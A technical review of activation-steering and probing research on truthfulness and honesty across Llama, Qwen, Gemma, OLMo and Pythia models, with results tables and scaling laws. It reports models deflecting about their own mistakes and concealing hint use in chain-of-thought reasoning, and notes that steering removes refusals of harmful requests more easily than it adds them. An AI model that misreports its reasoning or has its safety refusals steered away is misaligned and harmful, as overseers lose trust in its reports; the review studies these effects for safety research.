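In *REAL*, Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025) suspected that ITI's linear probes pick the wrong heads. Their method, also called REAL, trains a small network for each head to compress the head's output into a short sequence of discrete codes. Two more models learn which sequences are typical of true and false answers, respectively. A head scores well if the ratio of the two models' probabilities separates true from false answers on held-out data.

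REAL then steers the 48 best heads with the same kind of difference-of-means vector as ITI, so the comparison mostly tests the choice of heads. REAL also steers higher-scoring heads more strongly, but turning this off barely changed the result on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The table gives MC1 scores.

| Model | No steering | ITI | REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 25.5 | 27.4 | 34.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 26.9 | 32.9 | 39.3 |
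| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 28.5 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 35.4 | 35.0 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 38.6 | 36.7 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5 | 30.7 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.2 | 24.5 | 44.4 |

ITI raised scores for the three models that started below 30 and lowered them for the others, slightly for the Llama models and severely for Qwen. ITI also made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct less truthful in free text, where an OpenAI model judged 76.1% of its answers truthful without steering, 57.5% with ITI and 80.6% with REAL.

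Zhan and colleagues suggest that grouped-query attention is the likely cause. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 use this design, in which several heads share some of their computations, whereas each head in the first LLaMA models had its own. No experiment isolates this factor. Head-level steering can work with grouped-query attention, since REAL succeeds by steering individual heads in the same models.

Steering too strongly may also have contributed. The table's ITI score for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which comes from REAL, was measured at strength 15, the value Li and colleagues chose for LLaMA-7B. When Zhan and colleagues varied the strength on Llama-2-7B-Chat, ITI scored 35.2 at strength 10, 32.1 at 15 and 21.9 at 30. If they also used 15 on Qwen, it may have been too strong there.

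*Steering When Necessary* (Cheng, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reports that on Qwen2.5-7B its method beat the unsteered model's MC1 by 24.6 points and ITI's by 23.5. This implies that ITI raised the score by about one point, whereas Zhan and colleagues found that it lowered the same model's score by nearly nine. Neither group found a substantial benefit from ITI on Qwen2.5-7B, but Cheng and colleagues found that it gained 4.9 points on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

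Cheng and colleagues' method steers a model only when its answer seems to be going wrong. Probes on 24 heads classify the text after each token. If the text is classified as likely to be false, the method goes back ten tokens and regenerates them, steering more strongly the higher that likelihood is. This raised scores on all six models tested, from the Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. Without going back, Llama-2-7B-Chat's combined score for truthful and informative answers fell from 80.6 to 62.1, below the 66.5 it had without steering. The multiple-choice gains may overstate the effect on the answers a model generates, because the probes can respond differently to each candidate answer and part of the gain may come from their accuracy as classifiers.

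Other steering methods have also worked on recent Llama models. *EasySteer* (2025) reports that a PCA vector raised multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA from 50.6% to 62.7% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. ITI lowered the same model's MC1 score. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) uses control theory to set the steering, and reports a gain of about 17% in truthful and informative answers for Llama-3-8B.

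Absolute scores from different groups are hard to compare. The judge Zhan and colleagues used rated 5% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's unsteered answers informative, while the one Cheng and colleagues used rated 99.5% informative.

### Honesty under pressure

Góral and colleagues used MASK to test honesty steering on seven instruction-tuned models: Llama at 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 at 3, 7 and 14 billion, and Mistral-7B. They compared ordinary steering at a single layer with a push that they spread over many layers according to a bell curve:

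α_ℓ = exp( −(ℓ − μ)² / 2σ² )

Here α_ℓ is the steering strength at layer ℓ, μ is the layer where the strength peaks, and σ sets the width of the curve. With μ = 16 and σ = 4, layer 16 gets the full strength, layers 12 and 20 get 61% of it, and layers 8 and 24 get 14%.

| Model | No steering | Single layer | Spread over layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 23.4 | 20.9 | 30.1 |
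| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 18.9 | 40.7 | 32.9 |

Steering across multiple layers produced its largest gain over no steering in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where honesty rose from 20.8 to 38.0. In Mistral, steering a single layer worked better. According to the abstract, multi-layer steering beat both no steering and single-layer steering in six of the seven models, but according to the conclusion, it beat single-layer steering in only five. Mistral is one exception, and it is unclear whether there was a second.

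Góral and colleagues searched for the best layer and strength separately for each model, so the Qwen losses do not come from reusing another model's settings. Either no setting in the search helped the two Qwen models, or the best one on the tuning questions failed on the other questions. The final scores cover the whole benchmark, including the quarter used for tuning, which should inflate the results for both kinds of steering.

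In both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, distributing the steering strength across layers in a bell curve gave a larger gain than distributing the same total at random, evenly over all layers, or evenly over a block around the best single layer.

Herbster and colleagues obtained larger gains by correcting individual tokens at one layer. To build the vector, they wrote 50 scenarios in which the model has made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and a user asks about it. They wrote two versions of each prompt, one instructing the model to report truthfully and one instructing it to deflect. They then fit a logistic regression to the resulting activations, which gave a direction, v, and a boundary, m, between the honest and dishonest sides.

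Their two new methods leave a token alone if its position along v, written ρ, is already on the honest side. Otherwise, one moves it to a fixed target, s, and the other reflects it across the boundary:

- Target: h' = h + (s − ρ)v
- Mirror: h' = h + 2α(m − ρ)v

If m is 0, s is 5 and α is 1, a token at −2 moves by 7 under the target method and by 4 under the mirror method. A token at −0.1, barely on the dishonest side, moves by 5.1 and 0.2 respectively.

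On Llama-3.3-70B, the target method raised the MASK score from 53.6% to 81.2%, and the mirror method raised it to 75.5%. The vector and settings came from the mistake scenarios, so this also tests transfer between datasets. Honesty on MASK also rose in Qwen3.6-27B. Even a constant push at one layer restored much of that model's honesty in the mistake scenarios, so single-layer steering does not fail in every Qwen model.

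When used to steer towards honesty, the target method reduced general capability in the Llama model but not in the Qwen model. In Llama, the activations for neutral text lay near or below the honesty boundary, so the method kept altering text unrelated to honesty.

### Does success depend on the model or the task?

Tan and colleagues steered Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat on 40 datasets, including TruthfulQA, and concluded that success depends mostly on the dataset. They applied each vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured the logit of the desired answer minus that of the other answer. A dataset's "steerability" is the slope of this difference against strength. A negative slope means the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

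Datasets that were easy to steer in Llama tended to be easy to steer in Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.77. The correlation fell to 0.59 when the researchers added instructions to the prompt that they had not used when building the steering vector. But a rank correlation compares only the order of the datasets. If steering had a tenth of the effect in Qwen that it had in Llama on every dataset, the correlation would be 1, even though steering would hardly work in Qwen. The result therefore helps to predict which behaviours will respond to steering in a new model, but not how strongly. It also comes from only two models and from multiple-choice questions.

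Averages also hid failures on individual inputs. In several datasets, the vector pushed almost half of the inputs the wrong way. This was partly because some vectors worked better when the desired answer was "Yes" or had a particular letter, even though the researchers had balanced these in the training data.

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) tested five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B and found that success depended on the combination of method, model and behaviour. All three models were easier to steer away from refusing harmful requests than away from hallucination (making things up or contradicting a supplied text), where the gains were modest and inconsistent. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), which mainly covers decoding methods, similarly concludes that the pairing of benchmark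 and model matters more than how sophisticated the method is.

These findings are compatible with those of Tan and colleagues, who used only one method. Some behaviours may be harder to steer in every model, even though the best method for each behaviour varies between models.

### Does the model respond to the direction or just to a large push?

A higher score after steering does not prove that the vector's direction caused the gain. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested whether the direction mattered by replacing a working vector with others of the same length. They used function vectors, which Da Silva and colleagues had also tried, to make a Llama model translate English into Spanish and a Qwen model change present-tense verbs to the past tense.

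The researchers shuffled the answers to the worked examples in each prompt, so the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They measured how much a vector raised the probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one. A score of 0 means no improvement, and a score of 1 matches the gain from copying in activations from a correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later one.

| Vector added | Llama | Qwen |
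|---|---|---|
| Vector for the task | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Other directions computed from prompts | at most 0.09 | 0.61 to 0.67 |
| Random direction | at most 0.09 | 0.18 |

The researchers computed two of the three alternative directions from the difference between correct and shuffled prompts for the same task. The third was a function vector for a different task. In Llama, only the original vector worked. In Qwen, all three alternatives worked at least as well as the original, and only the random direction was clearly weaker. The experiment tested each model at one layer on a single task, and neither task involved truthfulness. Because the tasks differed, the difference between the models' results may come from the task rather than the model family.

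The result still shows that comparing truth vectors only with random directions leaves a gap in the evidence. Li and colleagues showed that a random direction hardly helped LLaMA-7B. But a random direction was also weak in Qwen, where a vector for a different task worked well. A stricter test on TruthfulQA or MASK would compare the truth vector with vectors of equal length for unrelated behaviours.

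### Layer, strength and sign

The procedure for building a steering vector carries over between families with little change, but the best layer for applying it carries over only roughly. Tan and colleagues found that layer 13 of 32 worked best in Llama-2-7B and layer 21 of 40 in Qwen-1.5-14B, where the same relative depth as in Llama would have been layer 16. To steer Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty, Herbster and colleagues chose layer 26 of 80, about a third of the way up. They advise searching again for each model but concentrating on the middle layers, because the earliest and latest respond poorly.

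Steering strength is harder to copy from one model to another. In the experiments of Shih and colleagues, the effective vector had a length of 211 in Qwen and 20 in Llama. Activations also differed more between shuffled and correct prompts in Qwen, typically by 2.74, against 0.78 in Llama. Relative to this difference, the effective vector was still 77 times as large in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama, so rescaling the strength to suit the new model's activations would not have been enough. Vectors shrunk to the size of this difference had almost no effect in either model.

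The effect can even reverse direction from one model to another. For the methods that add a vector, Siu and colleagues search strengths from −3 to 3, which lets them subtract the vector if that works better. They also found that steering against hallucination moved political opinions by up to 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another, depending on the model. Anyone who steers a new model therefore needs labelled examples to check that the intervention helps, as well as to find its best settings.

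## Does steering weaken or strengthen as models grow?

Published results conflict on whether steering weakens or strengthens with model size. Larger models responded less in Llama 2 and OLMo 2, but more in several other comparisons. Most of these studies changed something besides size, such as the effective steering strength, the layer or the model family, and few tested truthfulness.

The truthfulness results in the previous section don't show a clear trend either. Zhan and colleagues' method produced a smaller gain in the larger Llama 2 chat model, while multi-layer honesty steering produced similar gains in the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5.

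### Weaker steering in Llama 2 and OLMo 2

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, steered the 7B, 13B and 70B chat versions of Llama 2. They used contrastive activation addition, the difference-of-means recipe that Tan and colleagues also followed. The behaviour was refusal: the model saw a harmful request, such as help with stealing money, and chose between an answer that refused and one that complied. Ali and colleagues added the vector at one layer at a time, tried every layer, and recorded how far the probability of refusing moved. The largest effect shrank with size, and they fitted a curve to it:

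y = 0.081 + 2.4 · exp(−0.42x)

Here y is the peak effect and x is the number of parameters in billions. The formula gives about 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for the 13B model and 0.08 for the 70B model. But the curve has three constants and the study has only three models, so a curve of this shape could fit almost any three values that fall and then level off, and there is no fourth model to test it on. The formula also fails for small models, because it gives 1.12 at 2 billion parameters and a probability can't change by more than 1.

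Nearly all of the decline comes between 7B and 13B. A fivefold increase in size after that lowers the effect by only one percentage point.

Steering results for refusal also may not fully carry over to truthfulness, because developers train chat models specifically to refuse harmful requests. Ali and colleagues found that, at all three model sizes, it was easier to steer the model away from refusing than towards it.

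In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) compared OLMo 2 at 7 and 32 billion parameters. To generate examples of bad answers for training safety classifiers, they steered the models towards hallucination, sycophancy, toxicity and unfaithfulness to a supplied text. They built vectors for each behaviour in four ways, giving 16 configurations, and steered all layers at ten strengths.

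Their measure of utility is the harmonic mean of three scores, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1: how clearly the answers show the target behaviour, how coherent they are, and how varied their vocabulary is. A single low score pulls a harmonic mean down sharply. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a harmonic mean of 0.25.

The 32B model had lower utility than the 7B model in 14 of the 16 configurations. In significance tests, the 7B model did better in eight configurations and the 32B model in two, and the other six were inconclusive. The larger model also scored lower on average for the target behaviour, so duller or less coherent text does not fully explain the decline.

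However, these comparisons pool results from all ten strengths instead of comparing each model's best result. If the 32B model responds well over a narrower range, its average will be lower even if its best result is just as good. Steering every layer also skews the comparison, because a deeper model is steered more times at the same nominal strength. The number of steered layers matters a great deal. In one test on the 7B model, the strength that produced the most useful training data was 0.7 when steering all layers and 9 when steering only one.

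A larger model that is harder to steer into hallucinating might still be easy to steer towards the truth. Deshpande and colleagues limit their conclusion to OLMo and describe earlier evidence on scale as contradictory.

### Stronger steering in other comparisons

The best-known evidence that steering strengthens as models grow comes from a study that steered Llama models towards 512 concepts. The researchers "observed that newer and larger LLMs were more steerable", according to UC San Diego's *A new method to steer AI output uncovers vulnerabilities and potential improvements*. Newer models also differ from older ones in their training data and methods, so this observation does not isolate the effect of size. The concepts were fears, personas, moods, kinds of academic expert and people who love a particular place, none of which is close to truthfulness.

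In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) used the same 512 concepts and found that success depends heavily on how researchers extract the vector. They compared activations on prompts with and without an added instruction, such as to act like someone afraid of marriage. Every prompt ended with the same few formatting tokens, which mark the start of the assistant's turn. The table shows how often steering succeeded in Llama-3.1-8B, by the token the activations came from.

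| Token used | Fears | Moods | Average of five concept classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the turn's header | 74.5% | 72.5% | 61.3% |
| The word "assistant" | 9.3% | 78.8% | 26.6% |
| End of the header | 10.3% | 99.0% | 49.3% |
| Line break | 12.1% | 96.9% | 39.9% |
| Chosen separately for each layer | 72.7% | 99.0% | 78.2% |

The original study used the end of the header. The method in the last row picks, at each layer, the token that attends most to the added instruction. Also changing the training labels and the choice of layers raised success to about 95%.

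The model is the same throughout, so a fixed recipe can create an apparent size effect. If the end of the header happened to suit a 70B model better than an 8B one, the larger model would look more steerable. A better recipe could also hide a real size effect, because once the 8B model succeeds on 95% of concepts, a larger model can beat it by at most five percentage points.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison because it uses five sizes of Pythia, a series of models that differ mainly in size. Each of the 23 concepts had two possible one-word answers, such as Europe and Asia. Billa applied the logit lens at every layer and counted a concept as "steerable" if the correct word was the top prediction for more than 10% of prompts at the best layer.

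| | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average peak logit-lens accuracy | 0.055 | 0.075 | 0.087 | 0.111 | 0.118 |
| Concepts counted as steerable | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Average measured steering effect | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.037 |

The rise from 5 to 9 concepts is therefore only a prediction about steering. The last row gives the actual effect, the average rise in the target word's probability when Billa added the vector. This effect more than triples between the smallest and largest models, but all of that increase had already appeared at 410M. The results show that steering is weaker in the smallest model than in the rest, but not that it strengthens steadily with size.

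### Steering models to admit what influenced them

In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) studied a behaviour closer to honesty. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and checked whether the models' written reasoning mentioned the hint. A model that follows the hint but gives other reasons misreports how it reached its answer.

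They tested Gemma-3 4B, Qwen-3.5 9B and Gemma-3 12B on three question sets: BBH (varied reasoning tasks), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (exam questions in many subjects). The hints were a Stanford professor's opinion, metadata that listed an answer, grading code that revealed one, and a tip obtained through unauthorised access. They tried all four hints on GPQA, but only the professor's opinion on BBH and MMLU.

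For each setting, they built a steering vector in four ways:

- The difference in average activations between responses that mentioned the hint and responses that did not.
- The same difference, computed from responses written to a template.
- A vector that they adjusted by gradient descent (repeated small corrections) until the model gave high probability to text mentioning the particular hint.
- A vector adjusted in the same way towards a general resolution to consider any hints in the problem.

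They then scaled each vector to a fixed length, 5 in the main results, and added it at one layer for every token the model generated. A judge model decided whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. The effect is the share of responses that gained a mention minus the share that lost one:

effect = (gained − lost) / total

When Gemma-3 12B was given the professor's hint, steering made it start mentioning the hint in 29% of MMLU responses and stop mentioning it in 3%, for an effect of +0.26. On GPQA, it started in 22% and stopped in 16%, for an effect of +0.06. Steering changed more responses on GPQA (38% versus 32%), but the direction of change was much less consistent.

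| Model | MMLU | BBH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | near 0 | near 0 | +0.02 |
| Qwen-3.5 9B | near 0 | near 0 | +0.05 |
| Gemma-3 12B | +0.26 | +0.10 | +0.06 |

The table covers the professor's hint and vectors built from the models' own responses. Gemma-3 12B's 90% confidence interval on GPQA includes zero, so its clear successes with this hint are on MMLU and BBH. Across all four hints, its average effect on GPQA was +0.07.

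On MMLU, steering only slightly increased how often Gemma-3 12B chose the hinted answer, from 32% to 35%. A larger increase would have suggested that steering raised the number of mentions just by drawing the model's attention to the hint. Among the responses that chose the hinted answer, the share that did not mention the hint fell from 31% to 5%. Steering also lowered accuracy by 7 points. On GPQA, the share of hint-following responses that did not mention the hint fell only from 39% to 37%, so the extra mentions came mostly in responses that had not followed the hint.

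Where steering worked, it mattered little which hint or dataset the vector came from. Nguyen and colleagues found that the effect of a transferred vector correlated with the effect of the vector built for the test setting at 0.87 across hints and 0.97 across datasets. Its correlation with its own effect in its original setting was only 0.11 across hints and 0.22 across datasets. Measuring both effects on the same questions inflated the high correlations. Using separate halves of the questions lowered them to 0.41 and 0.75, though part of the drop came from the extra noise in smaller samples. Nguyen and colleagues transferred vectors only between settings within one model, not from one model to another.

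The study is weaker evidence about size. Qwen-3.5 9B comes from a different family, so only the two Gemma models can be compared within a family. Nguyen and colleagues also fitted a probe at every layer, steered at the layer whose probe had the highest AUROC on the test questions, and measured steering on those same questions. This inflates the reported AUROC. It affects the steering results less directly, because they did not choose layers by how well steering worked.

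A larger problem is that the choice of layer may have been almost arbitrary. The probes had more weights than training examples, so they fitted the training data perfectly at every layer, and a probe's AUROC did not predict how well steering would work. For the four GPQA hints, the procedure picked layers 3, 32, 33 and 15 in Gemma-3 4B, two close to the end of the model. The smaller model may have responded to steering at layers the experiment never tried.

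### Possible explanations

**The vector may be too short or too long for the model.** A vector of length 5 is 10% as long as an activation of length 50, but only 2.5% as long as one of length 200. "The same strength" also meant something different in each of three studies. Nguyen and colleagues used the same vector lengths in all three of their models, Ali and colleagues scaled each vector to the average difference between paired activations, and Deshpande and colleagues used one set of multipliers for both OLMo models.

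The steering strength tested can change how models of different sizes compare, because more strength does not always produce more effect. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama-3.1-8B towards 50 behaviours and found that the target trait usually increased up to a moderate steering strength and then faded. Suppose a small model responds best at strength 2 and a large one at strength 6, with equally high peaks. Steering would appear to weaken with size if both were tested at 2, and to strengthen if both were tested at 6.

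A mismatch in length could explain the gap between the Gemma models only if it were much larger than threefold. When Nguyen and colleagues tripled the length from 2.5 to 7.5, the effect in Gemma-3 12B on MMLU stayed between +0.26 and +0.28, and the smaller model's average effect on GPQA stayed near zero.

Oddly, the effect stayed flat as steering strength increased. It may have levelled off at a strength below 2.5, or many different vectors added at that layer may have had a similar effect. The vectors from gradient descent were almost perpendicular to the difference-of-means vectors, yet they raised the number of mentions about as much. The experiments did not include random or unrelated vectors of the same length, and the results of Shih and colleagues show that these are needed to tell whether the direction matters.

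**Larger models may have less room to improve.** If a small model is honest on 50% of questions and a large one on 90%, steering that fixes half of each model's failures adds 25 points to the small model's score and 5 to the large one's. Steering would look weaker on the large model even though it fixed the same share of failures. Ali and colleagues give a similar explanation for why steering towards refusal worked less well than steering away from it: safety training had already moved the models close to maximum refusal. That explanation would account for their size trend only if the larger models refused more often before steering.

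A high starting point also limits steering by prompt. *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (2024) measured how far adding statements to the prompt could shift a model's expressed personality. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini already scored near one end of the openness scale, so it could hardly move further in that direction. More advanced models still tended to move further overall, and with fewer statements.

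Lower starting rates do not explain the larger gains that Nguyen and colleagues found. Without steering, the three models mentioned the hints on GPQA at similar rates (52%, 47% and 47%, from smallest to largest), but steering clearly raised the rate only in the largest. Without steering, Gemma-3 12B mentioned the professor's hint more often on MMLU (62%) than on GPQA (55%), yet steering raised the rate far more on MMLU.

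Ali and colleagues suggest that larger models "drown out" the steering vector because they do more computation after it is added. Each later layer adds its own update to the residual stream, so the vector may make up a smaller part of the total by the last layer.

Their numbers do not fit a simple version of this idea, in which each extra later layer weakens the effect by the same proportion. Steering worked best about 40% of the way through each model, which leaves about 19 later layers in the 7B model, 24 in the 13B model and 48 in the 70B model. The effect fell from 0.21 in the 7B model to 0.09 in the 13B model, which has about five more later layers. At that rate, another 24 layers would reduce it to about 0.002 in the 70B model, but the fitted value is 0.08.

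The effect of steering could also weaken over the course of an answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B towards unrelated concepts, such as body positions, while it answered a maths question. In some cases, the model began an off-topic answer, acknowledged the mistake and then wrote a more relevant one while the steering continued. AE Studio's *Endogenous Steering Resistance* reports that larger models in the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families did this more often, but calls the size pattern preliminary. The experiments used harmless distractions, and steering towards true answers may not trigger the same correction because it does not conflict with the task.

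**Larger models may represent concepts more clearly.** This would make their vectors more accurate and steering more effective. The Pythia results support clearer representation, since average logit-lens accuracy rose from 0.075 at 410M to 0.118 at 6.9B, but the measured steering effect stayed almost the same.

Within a single model, by contrast, logit-lens accuracy predicts well which concepts will respond to steering. Billa found a rank correlation of 0.86 between this accuracy and the steering effect in Pythia 6.9B. The logit lens shows whether a concept lines up with the model's output matrix, and a steering vector that points towards the target word in that matrix will raise the word's probability. This explanation suits one-word answers better than honesty, which can be expressed in many different words.

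As in Marks and Tegmark's experiment, accurate classification did not guarantee effective steering. Billa's trained probes were more than 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, but steering at the early layers had no effect. Bas and Novak found that, across their 50 behaviours, the distance between positive and negative examples had almost no correlation (−0.045) with how well steering worked. On MMLU, the probes of Nguyen and colleagues averaged a slightly higher AUROC in Gemma-3 4B (0.84) than in Gemma-3 12B (0.82), but steering worked only in the 12B model.

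One result from Nguyen and colleagues seems to support the idea that larger models have clearer concepts. For the professor's hint on GPQA, the vector from the model's own responses and the one from templates had a cosine similarity of 0.80 in Gemma-3 12B, but 0.26 in Gemma-3 4B and −0.01 in Qwen. However, the two Gemma figures come from different layers, layer 15 in the 12B model and layer 3 in the 4B model. At a middle layer, the template vectors for the four hints agreed equally well in both Gemma models, with an average similarity of 0.88. That agreement could come from the wording of the templates, so neither comparison settles the question.

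### How to separate the explanations

A proper test would use one family with many sizes, such as Qwen2.5, whose dense models range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each size, researchers would build truth and honesty vectors from several tokens, choose the token, layer and strength on one set of questions, and measure the effect on another. They would use TruthfulQA and MASK, and include random vectors and vectors for unrelated behaviours as controls. If a size trend remained, they could then change one factor at a time:

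| Possible cause | Change to the experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Vector length | Set strength as a percentage of activation length and test a wide range | The trend disappears when each model has its best percentage |
| Room to improve | Use questions that each model answers honestly about half the time without steering | The trend disappears on these questions |
| Dilution by later layers | Add the vector again at later layers to keep its share of the residual stream constant | Larger models respond as strongly as smaller ones |
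| Self-correction | Score the first attempt separately from the final answer | Larger models respond at first but then reverse the change |
| Clearer concepts | Give smaller models more training examples until their vectors are equally consistent across samples | Smaller models catch up |

The test of room to improve needs separate samples for choosing questions and for measuring the starting rate, because a model that does badly on a question by chance will tend to do better the next time, even without steering. Every comparison should also report both how many wrong answers steering fixes and how many correct ones it spoils. Otherwise, a strong effect with no consistent direction, like the one on GPQA that added mentions in 22% of responses and removed them in 16%, could look like successful steering.

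## How does reading truth from activations change with model size and family?

Probes read the truth of simple factual statements more accurately in larger models. This trend is much more consistent than the one for steering. Wu and Wei, who provide the best evidence, found it in every model family they tested at more than one size. However, the rate of improvement varies between families, and most of the evidence concerns plain statements of fact, with much less on negated statements, arithmetic or lying.

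### Early evidence from Llama 2

Marks and Tegmark argued in 2023 that a linear truth direction emerges as models grow. They compared Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using PCA to plot the activations for statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". In the 7B model, the statements clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, so a probe trained on one kind would tend to label the other kind backwards. In the 70B model, both kinds separated in the same direction.

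Probes also transferred between topics better in the larger models. Probes trained on both kinds of number comparison classified Spanish translations with more than 95% accuracy in the 13B and 70B models.

Three models from one family are weak evidence, and a follow-up suggests that size is not the only factor. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes transferred on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in both Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in the instruction-tuned version of the 70B model. The newer 8B model matched the older 13B one. The test was lenient, though, because any AUROC above 0.5 counted as success.

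Bao and colleagues also tested whether the probes could create the pattern themselves. They replaced the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and trained new probes on statements about animals. The AUROC fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the signal the probes detect comes from the model's training.

### A larger test

Easy statements are a poor way to measure improvement because probes soon score close to 100% on them. Wu and Wei built a harder dataset of 1.15 million short statements from Wikidata5M, a database of facts about people, places, organisations and creative works. The statements come in minimal pairs, which differ only in the words that make one true and the other false. In one pair, the true statement is that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army, and the false one is that he served in the United States Marine Corps.

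The false answer in each pair is the true answer for someone or something else, so a probe can't easily succeed just by learning that certain answers are usually wrong. The statements cover 37 relations, such as birthplace and political party, and their subjects range from famous to obscure. No relation appears in both the training and test sets, so a probe trained on birthplaces might be tested on marriages.

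Wu and Wei compared two types of probe:

- The last-token probe is a logistic regression on the activation of the prompt's last token at one layer.
- The CC++ probe, which takes its name from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++, reads all layers at every token. It smooths the scores along the text and uses the highest.

In a 7B model, the first has 3,584 weights and the second has 100,352. The main results cover 20 dense base models (models without instruction training) with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from five families: Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Gemma-4, Ministral-3 and OLMo-3. For each model, Wu and Wei trained the probes on ten different amounts of data, from 32 to one million labelled statements, and repeated each run three times. They report each probe's error as 1 − AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 0 for a perfect probe.

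### How error depends on size and labels

With a million labels, the CC++ probe's error fell from 0.18 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 in the largest. A power law fits the seven sizes closely:

E(N) = A · N^(−α)

Here N is the number of parameters in billions, A is the error at one billion, and α controls how fast the error falls as N grows. For Qwen2.5, A is 0.15 and α is 0.22, so each doubling of size multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22), or 0.86. No model's error is more than 0.012 from the curve. In absolute terms, doubling helps larger models less, lowering the error by about 0.02 from 1B to 2B but only about 0.01 from 36B to 72B.

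A second law adds the number of training labels, D:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N)

With no labels, the last fraction equals 1 and the error is 0.5. As the number of labels D increases, the fraction approaches zero and the error approaches E(N), the lowest error a model of that size can reach. The error is halfway between 0.5 and E(N) when D = B/√N, so a model four times as large needs half as many labels to reach that point. For Qwen2.5, B is 3,400.

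The table applies the law to 1,000 labels in the models sold as 7B and 72B, which have 7.6 and 72.7 billion parameters.

| Step | 7.6B | 72.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible error, E(N) | 0.096 | 0.058 |
| Distance from guessing, 0.5 − E(N) | 0.404 | 0.442 |
| D√N | 2,760 | 8,527 |
| Fraction of the distance left, B / (B + D√N) | 0.552 | 0.285 |
| Predicted error | 0.32 | 0.18 |

These predictions are rough. Across the 70 combinations of model and label count for Qwen2.5, the law is off by 0.03 (root mean square) and by at most 0.115. The 72B model reached an error of 0.15 with about 790 labels, so the predicted 0.18 at 1,000 is too high. For the 7B model, the law underestimates the number of labels needed to reach the halfway point, giving about 1,230, while a curve fitted to that model alone gives 2,130.

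The measured label requirements also rise and fall instead of declining steadily:

| Qwen2.5 model | Labels needed for an error of 0.20 |
|---|---|
| 0.5B | 310,000 |
| 1.5B | 11,000 |
| 3B | 3,100 |
| 7B | 6,200 |
| 14B | 2,100 |
| 32B | 4,700 |
| 72B | 480 |

The number of labels needed falls greatly overall, but the 7B model needs twice as many as the 3B model, and the 32B model more than twice as many as the 14B model. The square root in the second law is also approximate. When Wu and Wei fitted the exponent of N instead of fixing it at 0.5, they got 0.51 for Qwen2.5 but only 0.11 for Ministral-3 and 0.16 for Gemma-4.

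Larger models also give a probe more activation values to read. The CC++ probe has 21,504 weights for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 655,360 for the largest. To check whether the extra layers explain the improvement, Wu and Wei compared models of different sizes with the same number of layers, such as Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B, which both have 28. On average, the error still fell by as much as the size law predicts. They could not rule out activation length as an explanation in the same way. Across families, activation length predicted the CC++ probe's error on true and false statements slightly better than parameter count did.

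The last-token probe follows the same size law, and its error falls by 18% each time model size doubles in Qwen2.5. Its error falls more gradually as labels increase, so its label law needs one more constant. With few labels, it beats the CC++ probe, by up to 0.28 AUROC on the 72B model. With a million labels, the CC++ probe is ahead by 0.08 on the 0.5B model, but by less than 0.005 on the 32B and 72B models. With that many labels, a probe that reads one activation from a well-chosen layer of a large model is almost as accurate as one that reads every activation in every layer.

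### Differences between families

The table shows the CC++ results for each family. The errors at 8 billion parameters come from the fitted size laws and assume a million labels.

| Family | Models tested | Largest size ÷ smallest | Each doubling multiplies error by | Error at 8B | Labels to get halfway at 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | 12 | 0.76 | 0.057 | 140 |
| Gemma-4 | 4 | 6.1 | 0.79 | 0.072 | 440 |
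| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 147 | 0.86 | 0.094 | 1,200 |
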